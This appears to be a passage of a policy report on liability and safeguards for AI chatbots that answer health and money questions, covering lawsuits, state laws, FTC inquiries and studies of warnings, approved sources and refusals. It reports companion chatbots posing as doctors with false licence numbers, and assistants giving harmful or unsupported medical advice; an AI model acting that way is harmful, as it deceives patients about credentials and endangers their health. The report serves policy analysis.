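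A 2025 ruling on debt advice may be a better guide to licensing laws. Upsolve, a charity, wanted to train volunteers without law degrees to help New Yorkers being sued over debts. A trial judge had stopped the state from enforcing its licensing rules against the project. The federal appeals court in New York set that order aside because the judge had applied too strict a test. The rules restricted who could give legal advice, whatever its content or viewpoint. If California courts reasoned the same way, a medical licensing law would have a good chance of surviving OpenAI's objection.

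The order Winters wants against OpenAI is more vulnerable. Damages would punish one set of harmful answers, but an order to refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment would also block accurate information for everyone else. A judge could avoid much of this problem by ordering a specific warning or a change in how ChatGPT handles emergencies.

### Section 230 and who wrote the answer

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability only for content that other people create. It does not cover anything a company was responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing. OpenAI has already raised section 230 as a defense against a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

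OpenAI would have to argue that ChatGPT's sentences came from other people, such as the people who wrote its training data. If that were enough, section 230 would protect nearly everything a language model writes, including facts it made up. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, say it does not cover generative AI. Their opinion does not bind a court, and no appeals court seems to have decided the question. But Winters has the better argument on the wording of the law, since no other person had written about his dizziness or his recliner.

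A search-grounded assistant has a more plausible defence because it works from identifiable web pages. In 2016 a federal appeals court threw out a claim over a Google snippet that placed a man's name beside a reference to a child sex offence from another case. Google's software had cut and combined the text, but the words came from someone else's website. An assistant that only quotes a false page about bixonimania could rely on this ruling.

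Section 230 gives less protection the more the software changes a source's meaning. In a 2008 case about a flatmate-finding website, another appeals court said that an editor who removed "not" from a statement that somebody did not steal an artwork would be responsible for the accusation. The liver test summary that kept a hospital's numbers but dropped the note about adult men resembles this example, though the court had in mind a deliberate change. Google would have little chance of using section 230 to defend the advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, because none of the cited pages contained it. The Munich court relied on much the same point when it treated the accusation of fraud as Google's own statement.

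The same records could help both sides. If OpenAI claims that a retrieved page supplied the harmful advice, it may have to disclose what ChatGPT retrieved and whether it opened the page. A patient could then learn that the page gave the correct dose.

### Pennsylvania's case and five more false doctors

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot that claimed to hold a medical licence. A state task force had been looking since February for AI systems that posed as licensed professionals. An important allegation is that the chatbot gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. No court seems to have ruled on the state's allegations.

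Spotlight PA, a non-profit newsroom, then tried the same thing on other sites, first identifying ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor or, where necessary, wrote a description of one, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reports that chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all claimed to be licensed in the state and gave false licence numbers.

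The test shows that this behaviour is not unique to Character.AI. It does not measure how often ordinary users encounter it, because the reporter set out to find a doctor and asked for the number. Someone who has just typed a description of a fictional doctor is unlikely to believe the doctor is real, but a lonely or confused person who finds a ready-made psychiatrist on a site could more easily be deceived.

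A false licence number is much easier to prove than bad medical advice. The state can check the number in its own register. It does not need to find an injured patient or have an expert explain what a competent doctor would have written. Character.AI can reply that it labels its characters as fictional and that users create many of them. Section 230 might protect the company when a user describes a character as a doctor, but it would be less likely to do so when the company's own model invents a licence number.

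The case has limited relevance to ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews, which do not normally claim to be doctors. If Pennsylvania won only because of the false credentials, companies could comply by removing them and leaving the medical advice unchanged. A ruling that the diagnosis itself was unlicensed practice would affect search-grounded assistants far more.

### State laws on professional titles

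Several states have decided not to wait for courts to apply old licensing laws to AI.

| State | What the law restricts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California (AB 489) | AI that uses protected health titles, or implies that a licensed human is providing the care | Health licensing boards |
| Oregon | AI that uses nursing titles, such as "registered nurse" | State nursing board |
| Nevada | AI that its provider presents as able to provide professional mental health care | State health division |
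| Illinois | Therapy by AI without a licensed professional | State professional regulator |

California's AB 489 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers advertising and a system's "functionality", so a company can break the law through what its chatbot writes as well as through its marketing. The complaint in the Winters case quotes the law's ban on implying that advice comes from "a natural person in possession of the appropriate license". This ban would probably cover a chatbot that introduces itself as Dr Smith, but not one that first explains that it is an AI and then recommends a dangerous dose.

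Winters relies on AB 489 as well as the older licensing law, but AB 489 is a weak basis for his claim. He fell ill almost six months before it took effect, and courts normally presume that a new law does not apply to earlier conduct. He also does not allege that ChatGPT claimed to be a human doctor, only that its confident tone and use of his medical history implied a licence. If tone were enough, almost any fluent answer about symptoms could break the law.

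The Illinois law comes closer to regulating the advice itself, because it prohibits AI therapy even when the AI claims no professional title. It covers only mental health, so it would not have helped Winters with his clots. Both approaches could fail to cover a search-grounded assistant that misreports a drug label without claiming to be a professional.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida is suing OpenAI under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and judge-made law. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General says the state has personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements and makes its other allegations on information and belief, which means it expects to prove them later. A deception case built on public statements avoids some of the difficulties Winters faces, because Florida can compare what OpenAI told consumers with how ChatGPT behaved, without proving how a particular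 answer affected someone's health.

The state can seek an order to stop a practice, penalties of up to $10,000 for each deliberate violation, and damages on behalf of consumers. But the Act excludes claims for personal injury and death. If a Floridian paid $240 for a year of ChatGPT because of a misleading statement about its safety, then ran up a $60,000 hospital bill by following its advice, the Act might help recover some of the subscription but not the hospital bill. To recover the hospital bill, the patient would need a claim like the ones Winters is making in California. As far as public reports show, OpenAI has not lost any part of the Florida case.

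### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC has opened an inquiry but has not sued. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The inquiry began in the summer, and the FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

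A subpoena compels a company to provide information and is not a finding that the company broke the law. The reports do not say that the FTC is concentrating on health or financial answers, but the agency could use what it learns about safeguards to examine those answers.

To prove deception, the FTC would first have to identify a claim that consumers would take from the company's words or product. A vague promise to improve human health would be much harder to challenge as deceptive than a specific claim. If a company advertised that its assistant checks medical answers against reliable sources, internal tests showing that it often wrote from search snippets could be powerful evidence. The FTC would not have to find an injured patient.

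The FTC could bring an unfairness case without proving that a company made a false promise. The companies would argue that users can avoid injury by consulting a doctor, and that the benefits of quick information for millions of people outweigh the harm. The FTC would have a better case where users cannot detect the danger, such as when a link appears to support a dose but does not. It could also propose a remedy narrower than a ban on medical answers, which would make it easier to preserve the benefits.

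The FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the FTC finalised a settlement that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims about its product without evidence. DoNotPay had compared its product directly to a lawyer, whereas OpenAI repeatedly says that ChatGPT is not a doctor. To bring a similar case against OpenAI, the FTC would need to find other statements that gave users a different impression.

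Harmed users might get little even if the FTC won. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's usual method of obtaining refunds directly from federal courts. The FTC can still recover money for consumers, but the process is slower. It generally has to win an administrative order first and then prove that the company acted dishonestly or fraudulently. A settlement can be quicker, but it would be more likely to refund subscription fees than to cover the cost of intensive care.

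### Why there are no matching cases about money

No American court case or enforcement action seems to have targeted the maker of a general-purpose chatbot for giving a user wrong investment or debt advice. Existing cases about AI and money mostly concern what financial firms say about themselves. In 2024, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

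Errors in financial advice are often less visible than medical ones, so the absence of lawsuits over AI financial answers does not show that those answers are safer. Someone who picks a poor fund may never find out that better advice would have earned them more. An injured patient, by contrast, has medical records and can usually identify a date when something went wrong.

The law also treats financial losses differently from physical injuries. Strict product liability generally does not cover a purely financial loss, and negligence law covers it only in narrow circumstances, such as when a company supplies false information to guide a particular kind of transaction. The Investment Advisers Act gives users of free services little help, because people who sue under it mostly recover the fees they paid.

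The losses can also be too small for a lawyer to take the case. One example is the borrower whom ChatGPT told to apply to the expired Fresh Start scheme. The federal government can collect up to 15% of a defaulting borrower's disposable pay. If that pay is $2,400 a month and the mistake delays a proper solution by three months, the borrower could lose $1,080. Arbitration terms that forbid class actions make it harder to combine hundreds of such claims into one worth bringing.

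Small claims can succeed when a company's own chatbot misleads a customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada was selling him the ticket, so the tribunal readily found that it owed him a duty of care. OpenAI would argue that it has no such relationship with a borrower who asks about a government scheme.

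Debt advice may still give an American regulator the clearest opportunity to act. The bankruptcy website lost its case even though software had made the decisions, and Escher and colleagues found that current chatbots often give legal advice that courts reserve for lawyers. Federal law also puts credit counselling and help with managing debts under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's oversight as financial services. The Bureau could try to treat a chatbot's personalised debt plan as one of these services, and unlike the FTC it can readily seek refunds and damages for consumers. It has sharply reduced enforcement since 2025, so the first such case may be more likely to come from a state.

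## Safeguards tried so far

Scott Winters wants a court to make ChatGPT refuse every question about diagnosis and treatment. Most safeguards that companies and researchers have tried are milder, and a company can introduce them without a court order. Nearly all the evidence about them concerns health, and much of it comes from tests of models, not of people who had to act on the answers.

### Warnings and referrals

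The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence telling people to check the answer or see a professional. It leaves the answer unchanged and works only if the reader becomes more careful.

Models seem to include medical disclaimers less often than they used to. Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported in npj Digital Medicine in 2025 that 26.3% of 2022 models' answers to medical questions contained a disclaimer, compared with 0.97% of 2025 models' answers. Apps also display permanent notices, but these can be easy to miss. The Guardian reported in February 2026 that the warning on Google's AI Overviews on health appeared only after the reader clicked "Show more", below the rest of the summary.

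The best evidence that a warning can change what people do is a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues at Princeton and Microsoft. They asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. People seemed to reject more of the wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

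A standing notice that AI can make mistakes is even less specific, so it probably has less effect. It also doesn't indicate which answers to doubt. The disclaimers the FCA has requested from AI companies could have the same weakness, since most of the young investors it polled already knew they should check AI's sources.

Referrals are more useful when they name a service the person can use. In the Australian consumer test, Gemini directed people who could not pay their mortgage to the National Debt Helpline, which is free. Advice to consult a financial planner would have been little help to them. For someone without health insurance, "see a doctor" can mean a large bill, so a good referral also has to convey how urgent the problem is.

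### Withdrawing particular answers

When Google removed its Overviews for two liver-test searches, reworded versions of those searches still produced summaries for a time. Google has long said that about 15% of each day's searches are new to it, so a list of blocked phrases will always be incomplete. The cosmetic clinic in Hamm had a similar problem with its filter for the German word for "specialist", because a chatbot could still call a doctor a leading expert in plastic surgery.

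Withdrawing an answer stops a known error quickly, and on a search engine the user loses fairly little because the ordinary results remain. A chatbot that withdraws its answer may leave the user with nothing. Blocking a whole subject would also cover reworded versions of the question, but it would remove many sound answers.

### Searching only approved sources

A company can also limit the assistant's searches to official guidance or a list of trusted sites, so that a page planted on somebody's blog cannot reach the answer.

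In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested a strict version of this. They took 687 UK government documents on public health subjects from vaccination to radiation and split them into 5,358 passages. An AI model had already written 7,929 multiple-choice questions, each from a single passage. For each question, software searched the passages and gave the best matches to one of 11 open-weight models.

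The search worked best when it combined keyword matching with matching by meaning. The best version ranked the right passage first for 80% of questions and in the top ten for 99%. Passages longer than about 700 words were harder to rank correctly, probably because they covered several subjects.

With these passages, ten of the 11 models answered between 95.6% and 99.5% of the questions correctly. The best score without them was 92.5%, by the much larger GPT-4.5, and people allowed a quick web search scored 88%. On the full set of questions, 92.5% means about 595 wrong answers and 99.5% means about 40. Llama-3.3-70B had the top score, but it had also written the questions, which may have helped it. MedGemma-27B had no such advantage and scored 99.2%.

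Multiple choice makes the task easier, since a model can sometimes eliminate wrong options using a passage that does not contain the answer. Feldman and colleagues therefore also gave the models 760 questions without options, along with up to 15 passages each. An AI judge found that the medium-sized and large models included the key points in roughly 88% to 97% of their answers, but that even the best model kept to the relevant guidance in only 64% of its answers.

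A parent might ask how long a child with chickenpox should stay off school, and the relevant passage says until all the spots have crusted over. If the model adds a correct sentence about itching from another official passage, the answer fails this test, because the judge saw only the passage the question came from. The 36% of answers that failed were therefore not necessarily false, but the 64% does show that restricting the sources didn't keep the models to the point.

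The study does not establish how many of these longer answers were accurate. Feldman and colleagues had two people check 100 answers, and on factual consistency the AI judge agreed with them barely more often than chance. The two people did not agree with each other especially well either. Every question had an answer in the guidance, so the study did not test whether a model's answer would state that the guidance didn't cover a question. A patient could easily ask such a question, for example about an unusual combination of medicines.

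*SePA* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) describes a health-coaching system with a looser restriction. It searches 35 approved web domains, including those of professional societies and major medical centres, as well as PubMed, a database of medical research. The software fetches the pages, removes menus and other clutter, picks out the most relevant extracts, and then instructs a language model to cite every factual claim.

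Four experts compared the system's answers to ten questions with those of a version without web search. Both versions used GPT-4o and the user's personal data. The experts, who did not know which answer was which, tended to prefer the one with search. The reported effect size corresponds to about 26 of 40 judgements in its favour. The published agreement levels imply that a majority of the experts preferred the version without search on two or three questions.

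This is a small result, and the panel was a psychology professor and three sports coaches. They were well placed to judge a training plan, but less so a question about a calf strain that had lasted two weeks. Neither study gave the other version access to the open web. That comparison would have been more useful, since most companies are choosing between searching everything and searching less.

The sources on an approved list also need checking. PubMed includes articles from Cureus, which published an article describing bixonimania as real, so Ozolcer and Bae's system could in principle have retrieved that article before its retraction. A narrower list would have excluded it, but the system would then find fewer answers about rare diseases. For savings rates, a list of government sites would be almost useless, because the rates are on the banks' own pages.

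### Opening the page before citing it

Software could block links to pages the model hasn't opened. This would deal with answers written from search snippets alone, which Walters and colleagues found were more often outdated.

For the user, this mainly means a longer wait, though a few more seconds seem reasonable for a dosing question. The company pays for more computing, and one 40,000-character block of a drug label is roughly 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

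An assistant probably needs to open the few most authoritative pages, such as the current label, and read them carefully, rather than open every result. Most of the models in Feldman and colleagues' multiple-choice test did best with three to five passages, and further passages added more noise than useful information. In the open-ended test, models departed from the relevant guidance more often when the right passage came lower in the list.

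Software that "opens" a page may also give the model only part of it. Ozolcer and Bae's software divides each page into pieces of 800 characters, about 130 words, and passes on only the pieces most similar to the question. If the gout tablet's usual dose is in one piece and the lower limit for people taking clarithromycin is in another, the model might receive only the first. A rule that checked whether the software had fetched the label would not detect the omission.

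### Asking for missing details

Some failures happen because the assistant lacks facts about the user. It can't learn from a web page whether a debtor has received court papers, so it has to ask. The clearest evidence that asking works comes from Bakshi and colleagues, who found that a single follow-up question made the models' investment advice more consistent.

Questions take effort to answer, and someone in distress might give up partway through. For debt advice, a company could start with the few questions that reveal immediate danger, such as whether the person has received a court claim or an eviction notice. A summary at the top of a search page appears before the company can ask the user anything, so the summary can only state the conditions on which its answer depends.

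Ozolcer and Bae's system avoids asking users many questions by adding details it already holds to the search. When a user asks how to reduce soreness, the search might specify a 21-year-old basketball player with high predicted soreness. The system leaves out the user's name but still sends their age, sport and health details to Google's search service.

For people new to the system, its general models predicted stress and injury risk less accurately than guessing the average. The system therefore gives new users only the soreness prediction until they have recorded enough days of data. This precaution is sensible because advice tailored to a false injury risk could be worse than general advice.

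### Declining to answer

Declining to answer is appropriate when the assistant lacks evidence or when any direct answer would be dangerous. Walters and colleagues found that just giving a model the option to decline made it more cautious. Medical questions based on a mistaken assumption are harder to handle safely. GPT-5 often gave unsafe information in response to them, even after researchers pointed out the mistake.

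How many correct answers a filter withholds depends on how well the system can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose it receives 1,000 dosing questions and would answer 100 of them wrongly. A filter that blocks 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones would stop 80 errors and withhold 90 correct answers. Of the 830 answers left, 20 would be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 10% to 2.4%.

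That is probably a good trade-off for blood thinner doses. For savings accounts, where an error might cost £37.50 a year, many people would prefer an answer. The assistant can also decline only part of a question. For example, it could refuse to explain how to remove a splinter from a diabetic patient's red toe but still say clearly that someone needs to examine the toe that day.

### Health products and company policies

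OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 as a separate space where people can connect medical records and fitness apps. Microsoft followed with Copilot Health in March, and Anthropic lets some US subscribers connect health records to Claude. A separate product makes it easier to apply stricter privacy rules and do more medical testing, but it can also make people trust the answers more.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch and published the results in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's sex and race to produce 960 answers. The product recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but 52% of its answers about emergencies recommended care that was not urgent enough. For example, it told patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to see someone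 within 24 to 48 hours. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people normally use the product, and has updated its models since. The result still shows that a health product needs testing even if it has a label and a separate tab.

The companies' general policies are more cautious than their health products. The table summarises policies and terms in place by the end of 2025 and product announcements from early 2026.

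| Company | General policy or terms | Promise about health answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nobody may use its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional | ChatGPT Health supports medical care and is not for diagnosis or treatment |
| Google | Users should not rely on generative AI for medical, financial or other professional advice | Health Overviews tell readers to consult a professional |
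| Microsoft | Users should not rely on Copilot for important advice | Copilot Health favours information from vetted health organisations |
| Anthropic | A qualified professional must review medical or investment advice that a business gives consumers using Claude | Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to health professionals |

Most of the general policies set conditions for users and do not promise how the assistant will behave. After OpenAI adopted its wording in October 2025, Karan Singhal, who leads the company's work on health, said ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed, in reply to some people who thought it would stop discussing health. Anthropic's review requirement similarly applies to businesses that build services with Claude, and does not require a doctor to review an ordinary user's question.

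Anthropic's consumer terms forbid people to rely on Claude to buy or sell securities, but someone asking about a pension is unlikely to know this. Microsoft's terms went furthest, describing Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". In April 2026 the company called this wording outdated and said it would change it. The label was hard to reconcile with a product Microsoft had just launched to explain people's medical records.

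Authorised firms already offer stricter finance products. EconoTimes reports that the FCA holds these firms responsible for AI services that other companies supply, so a bank could not send a misled customer to OpenAI for compensation. In October, the FCA also published examples of good practice, such as testing results across different groups of customers, but the examples introduced no new requirements. Users of these products get less choice, since a bank's assistant is unlikely to recommend a rival's better account.

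### A public guidance service

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, July 2026) recommended that the FCA consider bringing organisations together to develop a free AI service for financial information, guidance and support. The service would not depend on a bank or an AI company. It would draw on trusted sources and direct people to debt advice, pensions guidance and help with fraud.

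His main argument is that if the best models are available only to paying customers, or come with commercial interests attached, the people who most need help could get the worst answers. A public service would also have no incentive to favour sponsors.

Mills leaves most of the design open. The government could own the service, an outside company could supply it, or existing services could share one interface. He suggests that the Money and Pensions Service could run it, with the FCA as sponsor. The partners would first have to assess whether the idea is feasible and agree on who pays. He acknowledges that their incentives may not align. This is plausible for banks that profit from low-interest accounts.

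The proposal includes guidance on how to seek redress from financial firms, but does not cover what users could claim if the service itself gave them a wrong answer. It would also need to specify whether the service offers general guidance or personal advice, though a general reminder to check for guarantees could be enough for someone thinking of switching an old pension.

The guidance service does not exist yet. When the FCA published the review, it presented all seven recommendations as ideas for its board and executive to consider. It took up six of them in October. The one left out could plausibly be the guidance service, because it is the furthest from a regulator's ordinary work. By early December the FCA did not appear to have announced a budget, an operator or a launch date for it.

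### The case against heavy restriction

A refusal affects people least when they can call a doctor or pay an adviser instead. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. It also counted nearly 600,000 health messages a week from parts of the United States that are far from a hospital. OpenAI has an interest in the subject, and its figures show demand for health answers but not whether those answers help people.

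Professional Adviser reports that four in five less experienced investors under 40 have used AI to help with investing. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, a response to Mills's consultation, accepts that accurate AI advice could benefit consumers. The charity, which provides regulated debt advice itself, also reports that the AI answers it sees lack nuance. It therefore has reason to worry both that AI will give bad answers and that it will give none.

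Evidence that the answers are good is stronger than evidence that people end up better off. In the September audit of Google's Overviews, blocking every answer on when to seek emergency care would have removed about 21 poor answers and about 392 sound ones. The favourable results in *AI Financial Advice* come from simulations, not from following real savers over time.

An Oxford-led trial, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, is the most serious challenge to this argument. Its 1,298 participants in Britain read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three AI models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, often a search engine. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer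 than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models were GPT-4o and two others of its generation, and the participants were imagining an illness, so a sick person using a current assistant might do better. But if the result held, people who lost access to a chatbot's medical answers could do about as well with an ordinary search. The problem seemed to lie largely in the conversations, in which people left out important symptoms and the models often mixed good suggestions with poor ones. A ban would not fix that for people who then turned to a search engine, but an assistant that asked about the missing symptoms might.
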